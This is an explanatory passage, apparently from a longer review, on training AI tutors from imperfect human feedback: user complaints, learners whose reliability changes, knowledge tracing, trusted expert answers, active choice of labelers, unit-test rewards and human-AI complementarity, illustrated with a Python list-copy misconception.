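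Liu and colleagues had less success using the content of complaints to train models. They took conversations in which a user was dissatisfied and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite the answer, either from the original request alone or with the complaint included. They trained two seven-billion-parameter models on the new answers. The table shows the results for conversations from WildChat on two tests, which use different scales. MT-Bench has short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex ones.

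| Model and test | Before training | Answers written without the complaint | Answers written with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.1 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on users' complaints helped models with short questions but hurt them on complex ones. When the conversations came from another source, it helped only one of the two models on short questions. One explanation the researchers offer is that a complaint often reveals something the user wanted but hadn't asked for. Training a model to guess what users leave unsaid may make it worse at following a request that is already clear. If one student asks a tutor to leave out technical terms, the next student may still want them.

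In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the usual tests underestimate how useful complaints are. They took good answers to difficult questions and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash insert a mistake into each, such as reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential condition from a database command. The same model and a smaller one, Qwen3-8B, then each tried to improve the answers, with different amounts of help from a simulated user. The table shows the percentage of inserted mistakes they fixed.

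| What the user said | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86 | 49 |
| That the answer was wrong | 90 | 60 |
| What the mistake was | 93 | 66 |
| How to fix it | 96 | 81 |

Telling the models only that something was wrong still helped, especially the weaker one. A beginner can usually report this much when their program prints the wrong list.

The researchers then asked a stronger model to compare revisions made with and without the user's help, using only cases where the revision made with help had fixed the mistake and the other hadn't. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge preferred the corrected answer only 55 percent of the time. In real conversations, the figure was 34 percent. Gemini was also worse at recognizing someone else's correction of a mistake when it couldn't fix that mistake alone. Similar automatic judges scored the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments,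 so the scores may have missed some of the value of users' complaints.

But the same model inserted the mistakes and wrote the feedback, so the simulated user was always right. In the real conversations, a revision counted as successful if it did what the user had asked. By that standard, a tutor that gave in to a student who insisted that `b` is a copy would have counted as successful. The automatic check for success also agreed only weakly with human annotators on real conversations, so the 34 percent figure is uncertain. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over from revising answers to training, but they haven't tested this.

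### Judgments that learners can make

The useful reactions in these studies came from people who could observe what they were reporting. The table shows whether a student could do the same for each report they might give the tutor.

| What the student reports | What the student can see | What the student may not know |
|---|---|---|
| "My program now runs" | The output for the inputs they tried | Whether it works for other inputs |
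| "I did not understand this" | Their own confusion | Whether the explanation caused it |
| "That isn't what I asked" | What they meant | Whether they asked about the real problem |
| "This was too long" | How much they wanted to read | Whether a shorter version would teach them as much |
| "I learned a lot" | How the explanation felt | What they could now do without help |
| "This explanation is correct" | Whether it fits what they believe | Whether what they believe is true |

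A student's report that the program runs is evidence for the tutor's code, but not necessarily for its explanation. Suppose the tutor tells a student to replace `b = a` with `b = a.copy()`, then wrongly explains that `b = a` also made a copy and that `append` changes every list with the same contents. The program will work, so the student will have good reason to be pleased. If the college trains the tutor on the whole message, the tutor will learn the false explanation along with the correct code. The college can avoid this by asking students about the program and the explanation separately.

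A student who says "I did not understand this" is giving reliable evidence of confusion, but the absence of such a report doesn't mean that the student understood. Someone who believes that `b = a` makes a copy may find a wrong explanation perfectly clear and a correct one confusing. The Harvard experiment is also a reason not to treat every difficulty as a fault in the teaching. The college could use reports of confusion to find explanations for a lecturer to review, without automatically training the tutor to avoid them.

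Before asking whether an explanation helped, the tutor could also ask the student for a prediction they can check. For example, it could show a new program in which two names refer to the same list, ask what the program will print, and then have the student run it. A correct prediction would give the student better grounds for calling the explanation helpful, while a wrong one would show them that they still have something to learn.

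## Does it matter that the people giving feedback are improving?

A student who can't judge an explanation of the list bug in October may judge it well by December. Most methods for discounting unreliable feedback give each contributor one fixed error rate, so they treat the October and December labels alike. Suppose students are right about a certain kind of program 50 percent of the time in October and 90 percent in December. A method that averages the two assumes every label has a 70 percent chance of being right. If two October labels say a program is fine and one December label says it has a bug, the method favors "fine" by 7 to 3. But the October labels carry no information at 50 percent accuracy, so the odds should be 9 to 1 in favor of "bug", based on the December label alone.

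Some researchers have let reliability vary over time for other reasons. Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, model workers whose accuracy depends on how much attention they are paying. *An Active Learning Approach for Jointly Estimating Worker Performance and Annotation Reliability* (2014) describes a method that estimates each annotator's accuracy at every step to decide whom to ask next. Attention rises and falls, but students mostly improve with practice, so the direction in which they change their answers is also evidence about which answers are right.

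Suppose 70 of 100 students say in October that `b = a` makes a copy. By December, 18 of them have dropped that answer and 3 of the other 30 have adopted it. A majority still holds the misconception, 55 to 45. Assume that over a term 25 percent of students with a wrong answer correct it, while 10 percent of students with the right answer get confused and abandon it. If `b = a` did make a copy, we would expect about 7 students to drop that answer and 7 or 8 to adopt it. If it doesn't, we would expect 17 or 18 to drop it and 3 to adopt it, which is almost exactly what happened. The switches point to the right answer even though the majority was wrong both times. This works only if students learn more often than they get confused, and a misleading lecture in November could make the switches point the wrong way.

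### Inferring a goal from someone's progress

The way people improve can also reveal what they are trying to achieve. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) imagine Bob watching his friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather in a language Bob doesn't understand. He can still see which moves Alice gives up and which she makes more often, and the question is whether he could use this to work out the aim of the game and then beat both players. Earlier methods for inferring goals from behavior assumed that the person was already an expert. A learner's abandoned mistakes also show what to avoid.

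Jacq and colleagues assume that learners improve in a particular way. At each stage, the learner estimates how well every action would turn out if they otherwise carried on as before. They then choose each action with a probability proportional to

e^(value/α)

where α sets how random their choices are. For two actions at α = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry rule, and an observer who knows α can work backward from the choices to the values much as developers do when they fit a reward model. Jacq and colleagues prove that a single stage of improvement is enough to recover rewards that lead to the same best strategy as the real ones, provided the observer knows exactly how the learner behaved before and after it and how actions affect the situation.

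In the experiments, computer programs took the place of Alice. On a small grid, the watched program had improved its score from −19.7 to 0.7, and the observer used what it inferred to reach 5.7, the best possible score. The method also worked on three of four simulated robots, where the observer made 1.4 to 1.5 times as much progress as the watched program. On the fourth, a hopping robot, the observer ended up worse than the watched program had been at the start. The robot fell over so often early in training that the method may have inferred that falling was the goal. The researchers had also stopped the watched programs before they finished learning, which made them easier to beat.

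*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) points out that people don't improve at every stage. The paper assumes instead that each change in behavior goes in the direction that raises the learner's reward fastest, even if the learner overshoots and does worse for a while. Its method describes the reward as a weighted sum of known features and finds the weights that best explain the changes. The method recovered the goals of four kinds of learning program, including one on which Jacq and colleagues' method failed, and found a good reward for the hopping robot.

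*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues, 2024) keeps this assumption but represents the reward with a neural network, so nobody has to list the features in advance. However, the method assumes that the observer sees everything the learner does and that the learner's behavior changes in small steps of a known size. Because the steps are small, the method can pool several attempts in a row as if the learner hadn't changed between them. A student who suddenly realizes that `b = a` doesn't make a copy takes one large step, and pooling attempts from before and after that step wouldn't accurately describe the student at either time. All three papers tested their methods on programs instead of people, so none of the methods has faced this problem yet.

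### What a learner's choices can't reveal

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can be sure of under weaker assumptions about how someone learns. The observer sees each choice but not how well it turned out.

One of their two models assumes only that the learner's average regret approaches zero as attempts accumulate. Regret is the total reward a learner has lost by not choosing the best action from the beginning. For example, a student who has lost 20 points after 100 attempts and 50 after 1,000 has cut average regret from 0.2 to 0.05 points per attempt.

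Suppose a student tries different repairs for the list bug and ends up always writing `b = a.copy()`. A safe strategy for the observer is to predict that the student's latest choice is the best one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if each attempt is worth between 0 and 1 point, an observer who follows these predictions loses at most 1 point more in total than the limit on the student's own regret.

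But the observer can't tell how much worse the other repairs are. `b = list(a)` works just as well, but a student who never uses it would behave the same way if it didn't work at all. The observer would estimate its value the same in both cases, so the estimate must be wrong in at least one, however long the observer watches. A tutor that assumed the student's habits covered everything that works might mark `list(a)` as a mistake.

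The other model makes the stronger assumption that the learner keeps choosing by the e^(value/α) rule while their estimates of the values approach the truth. The learner then never stops taking inferior actions entirely, and how often they take each one shows how inferior it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows α can use these frequencies to estimate every difference in value. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of attempts, the observer's average error also shrinks toward zero.

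This is a strong assumption, because it means that a student who has learned everything will still choose inferior repairs at the same rate forever. The estimates are also sensitive to small errors when an action is rare. With two repairs and α = 1, mistaking a 60 percent share for 61 percent changes the estimated difference by 0.04 points, but mistaking 98 percent for 99 percent changes it by 0.7. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that some method can predict the learner's eventual choice probabilities with a guarantee that doesn't weaken when actions are rare. They show that such a method would also come with a guarantee about finding the best action.

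An observer who knows exactly how the learner explores can do better. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows how to estimate the rewards from the period when a learner is still trying things out. It also proves that the less a learner explores, the less an observer can find out. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) explains how severe this limit is for efficient learners, who soon stop trying inferior options. The smallest achievable error falls so slowly that halving it can require 100 million attempts instead of 100.

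### Helping someone who is still deciding

Some students are still finding out what they want from a tutor. A student who always asks for full solutions may never have tried working from hints. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) describes this situation as a game. In each round, a person suggests an option, an assistant decides which option to use, and only the person sees how well it went.

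If people already know what they like and only occasionally choose something else by mistake, an assistant does well to use whatever they have suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that this strategy can leave someone who is still learning what they like stuck with a worse option. For example, if a tutor's first full solution goes reasonably well, the student asks for another. The tutor keeps providing full solutions because they are the most common request, and the student never discovers that hints would have been better.

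The assistant can avoid this trap by making the person try every option occasionally, and less often over time, and otherwise using the person's most common choice. Chan and colleagues prove that this eventually leads to the best option, as long as the person most often suggests whatever has worked best so far.

They also simulated people with five different learning strategies, each choosing among four options for 50 rounds. One simulated person usually repeated the option that had worked best so far. An assistant that accounted for this strategy increased that person's successes by about 2, while one that assumed the person already knew the best option reduced them by about 4. The assistant that made this assumption left four of the five simulated people worse off than they were without an assistant. Assuming the wrong learning strategy could also do harm.

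The simulated person who gained the most from help learned poorly alone. This person repeated an option after a success and switched at random after a failure, so the assistant could tell from every choice how the last round had gone. A college could get similar information from real students by asking after each attempt whether it had worked.

### Estimating what a student knows today

Tutoring software already has a way to estimate how a student's knowledge changes, called knowledge tracing. The standard version assumes that a student either has or hasn't mastered a skill and updates the probability of mastery after every answer. Suppose a student starts with a 40 percent chance of having mastered lists. Students who have mastered the skill slip 10 percent of the time, and those who haven't guess correctly 20 percent of the time. After one correct answer, the probability of mastery is

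(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

The student may also have learned something from the exercise. If there is a 10 percent chance of this at each step, the estimate rises to

0.75 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.775

A wrong answer would have lowered it to about 8 percent, or 17 percent after the learning step.

These estimates could reflect changes in the student's reliability, which a fixed error rate leaves out. Before the correct answer, the student had a 48 percent chance of getting the next question right (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2). Afterward, the chance is 74 percent. If each question has five options and mistakes are spread evenly, the student's answer now favors the chosen option over any other by about 12 to 1, up from 4 to 1. The college could track mastery on exercises with known answers, such as predicting what a program prints, and use the result to weight the labels the student gave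 at about the same time. The exercises would have to test the same understanding that the labeling requires.

In *Knowledge Tracing to Model Learning in Online Citizen Science Projects*, Crowston, Østerlund and colleagues (2020) weighted volunteers' labels by each volunteer's estimated mastery. They used data from Gravity Spy, where volunteers sort images of disturbances in the detectors of LIGO, a gravitational-wave observatory. An image classifier gives each image a likely category, and each volunteer's weighted answer then raises or lowers the probability of that category. The finished labels can be used to retrain the classifier. In a simulation using volunteers' real answers, 62 percent of the images reached the required confidence, after an average of 2.7 answers each. The simulation didn't measure whether retraining on these labels would make the classifier more accurate.

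Most of the images had no known answer, so the system also judged volunteers by whether they agreed with the classifier. When a volunteer and the classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong category 75 percent of the time, compared with the 12 percent expected under the fitted model. Each shared mistake would make the volunteer seem more skilled and the wrong label seem more certain.

*Cross-domain-aware Worker Selection with Training for Crowdsourced Annotation* (2024) uses knowledge tracing to decide which crowd workers to keep. In *Visual Knowledge Tracing* (2022), Kondapaneni and colleagues followed about 150 people learning to classify images and suggested that similar methods could identify poor annotators early or find specialists.

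### When a learner settles on a misconception

Standard knowledge tracing has no category for a student who has learned something false. If the college traces "assignment" as a single skill and uses the same numbers as before, a student who answers three ordinary questions correctly has an estimated mastery of 99 percent. When the student then gets the list bug wrong, the estimate falls only to 92 percent, because the method treats the mistake as a slip. The student's labels on other copied-list programs still get nearly full weight. Tracing copied lists separately would lower that weight, but the method would still treat the student's wrong answers as unlucky guesses instead of predictable mistakes.

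Methods that infer goals from progress have a similar problem when progress stops. In Jacq and colleagues' model, a learner stops changing only after finding the best strategy, so an observer would take a mistake the learner has settled into for the goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' guarantee for the best action also fails if a misconception keeps losing the student points, because average regret then never reaches zero.

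A misconception may also cause a student no errors for a long time. Someone who believes that `b = a` copies a list can write many working programs, as long as none of them changes the list afterward. The student's regret on those programs is zero, and their results give them no reason to change their mind.

Petriconi and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by trying to recover only what learners believe about their options, even if those beliefs may be wrong. Their method needs learners who are still exploring, because once someone almost always makes the same choice, many different beliefs would produce the same behavior. In their simulations, the share of choices the method could use fell toward zero as the simulated learners settled on one option. For a student who has settled on the copying misconception, the college would have to create new evidence, for example with the prediction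 exercises suggested earlier.

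## How many trusted answers are needed, and where should they go?

Suppose 50 students label a set of programs like the one with the list bug. Thirty always say `b = a` makes a copy, and the other 20 always say it doesn't. The labels would be the same whichever group is right, so no statistical method can tell from the labels alone which one is. More students wouldn't help, because a split of 3,000 to 2,000 would be just as ambiguous. Accepting the larger group's answer means assuming, as Dawid and Skene's method does, that contributors are mostly right.

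The college needs information from outside the class. A trusted answer is a label known to be right because it comes from an expert, a test or a verified outcome. One is enough here, because the lecturer can run a single program and see which group was right. Even if one group is right on 90 percent of these programs and the other on 10 percent, one trusted answer favors the group it matches by 9 to 1, and two that match the same group favor it by 81 to 1.

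But the trusted answer has to be about a program on which the groups disagree. The lecturer would learn nothing about who understands lists from checking a program with a missing colon. If 2 percent of programs copy a list and the lecturer checks 50 programs at random, there is a 36 percent chance that none of them copies a list.

### Accuracy is not the same as value

Even if the college knew how accurate every contributor was, it might still choose the wrong ones to learn from. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies how to choose among several supervisors who train the same model. It starts from the misfit result, which is that a trained model inherits only the errors it can reproduce.

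Suppose two teaching assistants score explanations. The first has an average squared error of 5, of which 1 comes from overrating long explanations and 4 from being swayed by the font. The second has an error of 3, all from overrating technical terms. The tutor sees the text but not the font, so it ends up with an error of 1 if it trains on the first assistant's scores and 3 if it trains on the second's, even though the second assistant's scores are more accurate.

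The same applies when the college combines their scores. If the assistants' errors are unrelated, weighting the assistants by accuracy gives the first one three-eighths of the weight and leaves the tutor with an error of 1.31. Weighting them by the error the tutor inherits from each raises the first assistant's share to three-quarters and lowers the tutor's error to 0.75. Li and Cai prove that, after subtracting the error that would remain even with correct labels, the error from weighting by accuracy can be any number of times larger than the error from the best weighting.

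The college can't work out the better weights from unlabeled programs, because what the tutor inherits depends on the true scores. Li and Cai show this with an example in which two possible true scores produce identical data. Every item has three features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The trained model can use u and z but not v. The first supervisor's score is 2u + z + v and the second's is −2u + z − v. The true score is either ½u + v or its negative. The table shows the resulting average squared errors.

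| | Truth is ½u + v | Truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| First supervisor | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Model trained on the first supervisor | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Second supervisor | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Model trained on the second supervisor | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Best weight for the first supervisor | 5/8 | 3/8 |

If the first truth holds, a model trained on the first supervisor does worse than that supervisor, and a model trained on the second supervisor does better than the second supervisor. If the other truth holds, the reverse happens. The items, the supervisors' scores and the trained models are the same in both cases, so without trusted answers, any method for deciding whether training on a supervisor helps must be wrong at least half the time under one of the two truths. The safest weighting is an even split, which adds 0.25 to the error whichever truth holds.

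### What determines the number

A single trusted score would settle that example, because the two possible truths always have opposite signs. In practice there are many more than two possibilities, and the college has to estimate how the truth relates to each difference between the models that its supervisors would produce. With ten supervisors there are at most nine such differences. Li and Cai prove that, when the trusted answers are a random sample, the extra error from choosing imperfect weights is at most

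noise × unresolved differences / number of trusted answers

where noise is the average squared distance between the trusted answers and whatever the college could already predict. With a noise of 1, eight unresolved differences and 100 trusted answers, the extra error is at most 0.08. The size of the trained model doesn't appear in the formula. In simulations, going from two unresolved differences to eight multiplied the extra error by four, as the formula predicts.

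Some differences between supervisors don't require trusted answers. If two supervisors would produce identical models, it doesn't matter which one the college chooses. Knowing exactly how the supervisors learned can resolve other differences. Agreement among supervisors can also remove much of the need for trusted answers. Under a strict assumption about how the supervisors' errors relate to the trained models, the labels of three or more supervisors determine everything needed for the weights except one number. That number has to come from trusted answers, much as trusted answers are needed to choose between the 30 students and the 20.

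Deciding whether each supervisor is worth training on is a separate problem. In one simulation, Li and Cai counted how many trusted answers it took to get all these decisions right nine times out of ten. When the supervisors all raised the same question, about 100 to 110 were enough, whether there were 2 supervisors or 256. When each raised an unrelated question, the number rose from 175 for 2 supervisors to 749 for 256.

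With enough trusted answers, the college could train the tutor on those alone. Suppose the noise is 1, the tutor has about 100 independent things to learn, five differences between supervisors are unresolved, and even the best mix of supervisors adds 0.1 to the error. By Li and Cai's estimate, the supervisors are no longer worth using once the college has roughly 950 trusted answers.

These results cover squared error and linear learning, in which training on an even mix of two people's labels gives an even mix of the models trained on each person's labels alone. Adjusting only a language model's last layer can work this way, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't. All the tests used artificial data, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy and value differ in practice. The college therefore can't use the formula to calculate how many programs its lecturer should check, but it has reason to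 choose programs on which its contributors would teach the tutor different things.

### Asking people only about doubtful cases

Developers can save people's time by letting an AI system label the easy cases. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a version for comparisons:

1. GPT-4o picks the better answer in every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on those choices. The researchers then sort the comparisons by how strongly the reward model agrees with GPT-4o.
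3. They keep the choices with which it agrees strongly and reverse those with which it disagrees strongly. People label some of the doubtful ones.
4. A new reward model trains on the kept choices and the human labels, with each human label repeated several times so that it counts for more. The process then starts again from the sorting.

Human labels for 6 percent of Anthropic-HH raised accuracy on new comparisons from 74.7 percent, with GPT-4o alone, to 89.6 percent. On TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries, human labels for 7 percent of the dataset raised it from 78.8 to 88.0 percent. Because of how the comparisons were chosen, each human label added about 16 times as much accuracy on Anthropic-HH as it did when people labeled comparisons at random, and about five times as much on TL;DR. Five rounds of the same process without human labels raised accuracy on Anthropic-HH only from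 75.0 to 75.7 percent.

A model trained with DPO on the resulting Anthropic-HH labels beat its starting point 58.1 percent of the time, compared with 55.7 percent for a model trained on all the human labels. Xu and colleagues think their method did better because it left out some noisy labels.

The human labels were already in the datasets and came mostly from ordinary contributors, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those people. Yeh and colleagues found many unreliable choices in one of those datasets, Anthropic-HH. The results therefore don't show that a college needs expert answers for only 6 or 7 percent of its data. Even if 6 percent were enough, a dataset of 100,000 comparisons would need 6,000 expert answers, far more than one lecturer could check in an afternoon.

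Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested an AI fact-checker and online workers on 1,918 factual sentences by Google's Gemini that careful raters had already marked as accurate or inaccurate. The fact-checker, which could search the web, was right 87.7 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right 80.6 percent. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often it gave the same verdict. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while the workers were right 71.3 percent. Using the workers' verdicts on just those sentences, 15 percent of the total, raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent, even though the workers were less accurate than the AI overall.

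### Mistakes that raise no doubt

Both methods look for mistakes where an AI system is uncertain, but a shared misconception may not cause uncertainty. If the first labels came from the class instead of GPT-4o, a reward model would easily learn to prefer the explanation with the copying mistake. It would confidently make the same choices as the students, so the method would keep those choices and never show them to the lecturer. Xu and colleagues check a sample of the confident choices, less than 0.1 percent of the data, but mainly to catch a general misunderstanding of the task.

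Statistical rules for choosing the most informative questions have the same problem. In their survey of RLHF, Liu and colleagues explain that the information in a comparison depends partly on p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that a contributor prefers the first answer. This is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 when the model is 99 percent sure. If the model is 99 percent sure that people will prefer the copying explanation, these rules would therefore rank that comparison among the least worth asking about.

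The college should reserve some trusted answers for cases that nobody doubts, and choose them by topic. Suppose it has 20 topics, 2 percent of programs involve copied lists, and the tutor gets 70 percent of those wrong. If the lecturer checks 100 programs at random, the chance of finding no mistake about copied lists is 24 percent. Checking five programs from each topic takes the same amount of work and lowers that chance to 0.2 percent. This works only if copied lists are a topic of their own, so the lecturer has to know which misconceptions to look for.

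### Choosing whom to ask

Trusted answers are harder to get than students' answers, so the college also has to decide when a student's answer is good enough. A vote among students is enough for a topic such as loops if most of them are right and their mistakes are independent. The lecturer's time is better spent on copied lists, where the misconception would win a vote.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that the most reliable person isn't always the best one to ask. They extend the Bradley-Terry rule so that each person has a consistency, k:

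P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(k × (r_A − r_B))

A perfectly consistent person always picks the better explanation, whether it is slightly better or much better. Someone with a k of 1 picks it 55 percent of the time if the gap in reward is 0.2 and 88 percent of the time if the gap is 2. How often that person makes mistakes therefore reveals how large the gap is, which matters when a tutor has to trade one quality against another.

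Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 people comparing restaurants, some more consistently than others. Their method chose whom to ask by calculating whose answer would most improve the reward estimates. It learned faster than a method that always asked the most consistent person. It usually asked consistent people first, to learn which features were good or bad, and less consistent people later, to learn how much each feature mattered.

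*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) also considers when to ask and what a system gives up by asking. In one simulation, a system could spend each day either recommending a conference to a doctoral student or asking one of three professors which kinds of paper were more relevant. Choosing which professor to ask worked much better than asking one at random. It also earned more reward than asking the same professor for a fixed period and then stopping, which is closer to how most developers collect preferences.

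In another simulation, vaccine researchers chose among COVID-19 tests that differed in price and accuracy. Only the system that chose both when to test and which test to use identified the best vaccine and kept infections down during the trial. A system that never tested anyone scored slightly higher on average because it spent nothing on tests, but it never identified the best vaccine. A college that never pays for trusted answers could similarly save money but fail to learn which answers are right.

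Neither paper tested its method on real people. In both, everyone has the same goal and is at least as likely to choose the better option as the worse one, but a student with a misconception is more likely to choose the worse one. Both papers give each person one fixed level of consistency. Liu and colleagues describe newer methods that let consistency vary by topic and that jointly select which question to ask and whom to ask. A college could use such a method to ask a student about loops and the lecturer about lists.

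### Letting tests supply the answers

In programming, a computer can supply many of the trusted answers. *Direct Repair Optimization* (Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas, 2025) trained two three-billion-parameter models to repair beginners' Python programs without human labels. The training data were 690 incorrect programs that real students had submitted for 44 assignments, and the assignments' existing unit tests. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and checks the result.

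The model wrote several repairs of each student's program, with its reasoning. A repair earned 1 point if it passed every test and half a point if it failed some but passed more than the student's program had. It lost a point if it wouldn't run or was in the wrong format. A fully correct repair also earned up to 1 extra point for staying close to what the student had written, because a new program would teach the student little about the mistake. Reinforcement learning then made the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

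The researchers wanted to know whether practice at repairing programs would also improve the models' feedback, which they hadn't trained directly. For 711 other programs, the table shows the percentage of feedback that two language models both judged correct.

| Feedback | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the bugs | 37.4 | 43.5 | 49.6 | 59.8 |
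| Description of the fix | 34.5 | 40.5 | 39.1 | 51.6 |
| Hint | 67.5 | 72.6 | 85.1 | 90.7 |

Both models improved at everything in the table, but many of their explanations were still wrong. Training on feedback written by GPT-4o-mini raised Qwen's score for explanations to 72.4 percent, compared with 59.8 percent with tests alone. No person judged the feedback in either case, and GPT-4o-mini was one of the two judges, so the scores may favor the model trained on its feedback. All of the programs came from one institution.

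Unit tests take the college little work because someone writes them once and they can check any number of repairs. They would reliably reward replacing `b = a` with `b = a.copy()` if at least one test checks that the original list stays the same. But a passed test, like a student's report that the program runs, is evidence only for the tutor's code, not its explanation. To check the tutor's understanding as well, the college could give it the same prediction exercises as the students.

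### Helping people find mistakes

When no test exists, tools might help non-experts give answers that the college can trust, but the results so far depend on what the tool shows them. Jain and colleagues gave online workers different amounts of information from the AI fact-checker on the sentences where it was least confident. When the workers saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better without being misled when the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy rose from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. But as the workers improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and showing them the AI's conclusions made them less accurate. Students improve too, so a college would have to keep checking whether its tool still helped.

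*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 416 people and 3,957 questions. The tasks included spotting deception by an AI, judging whether its planned actions were safe and checking facts. Votes of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and a Claude Sonnet model was right 65.3 percent of the time. The people and the model often made different mistakes, so choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0 percent.

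The researchers tried two kinds of help. In one, the AI offered up to three possible answers in random order, with a reason for each. In the other, it divided the task into parts and filled in the ones it was confident about. Neither made much difference to overall accuracy, which was 61.7 percent with the first and 64.5 percent with the second. But people became much worse at catching the AI's mistakes. On questions that the AI got wrong, unassisted groups were right about 37 percent of the time, compared with 21 or 22 percent for assisted groups. The assisted groups gained accuracy mainly on questions that the AI would have answered correctly on its own.

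Shi and colleagues also tested 260 ways of deciding, question by question, whether to use the human or the AI answer. On average, these scored 0.3 points lower than always using whichever source was better overall. So sending doubtful cases to people doesn't always work. It worked for Jain and colleagues because their AI fact-checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy, and people did better than the fact-checker on the doubtful cases.

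People seem to benefit more when a tool points them to something they can check. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing requests for default judgments, which courts can issue when the person being sued doesn't respond. Reviewers decided whether each case met a list of requirements, and the assistant cited the relevant passages. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 percent.

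Another approach is debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before a debate and 57.6 percent afterward. Their accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which was not statistically significant. AI judges weaker than the debaters didn't benefit. By contrast, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate can help a weak judge label answers for training, in a setup where the judge sees the problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument. It also cites an earlier study of four oversight games, in which debate worked best but all four worked less well as the supervised system grew stronger.

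### When experts are wrong or disagree

So far, the lecturer has always been right, but real experts make mistakes, especially when they review an answer instead of producing their own. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and objected to 10 percent of the correct ratings. At these rates, if one rating in ten were wrong, only about a third of their objections would be justified. They also revised their own ratings about as often when the AI was right (17 percent) as when it was wrong (21 percent).

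A college could reduce this problem by having the lecturer label a program before seeing what the tutor or the class said. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making people decide before seeing an AI's advice reduced over-reliance. A second lecturer could then check the labels. If each lecturer makes independent mistakes on 5 percent of yes-or-no questions, both will be wrong on only 0.25 percent, and a third person needs to look only at the 9.5 percent on which they disagree.

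That won't work if experts disagree about what a good answer is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored the responses from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm. The psychiatrists had detailed instructions and had practiced together for 90 minutes.

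The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between the responses rather than between the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for the eight qualities, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. Across all the ratings it was 0.269, so about 27 percent of the variation came from the responses.

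If the rest were random error, the solution would be to average more ratings. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of n ratings as

n × 0.269 / (1 + (n − 1) × 0.269)

This is 0.53 for three psychiatrists, and it would take nine to reach 0.75, the usual standard for excellent agreement. For the least reliable quality, whether the AI made its limitations clear, it would take 32.

But much of the disagreement was consistent. On that same quality, one psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the responses a 2, and explained in an interview that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Another thought it was enough to suggest professional help without claiming to provide therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a response a 4, the first gave it a 2 in 96 percent of cases. A model trained on the average of 3 would learn a policy that neither psychiatrist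 had recommended.

The psychiatrists also had different priorities. One looked first for potential harm, another asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third paid most attention to cultural context. They disagreed more about responses to suicidal thoughts and self-harm than about most other subjects. Three people can't show how much psychiatrists disagree in general, and these three judged single replies without knowing anything else about the patient. But the study shows that hiring experts doesn't guarantee a single right answer to train on.

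The list bug is different because anyone can run the program, so two lecturers who disagree about what it prints can settle the matter in seconds. Checking whether an explanation helps beginners takes longer, but the college can give two groups of students different explanations and compare how they do on a new program without the tutor. Trusted answers to questions like these can correct the class's mistakes, even when the class is nearly unanimous.

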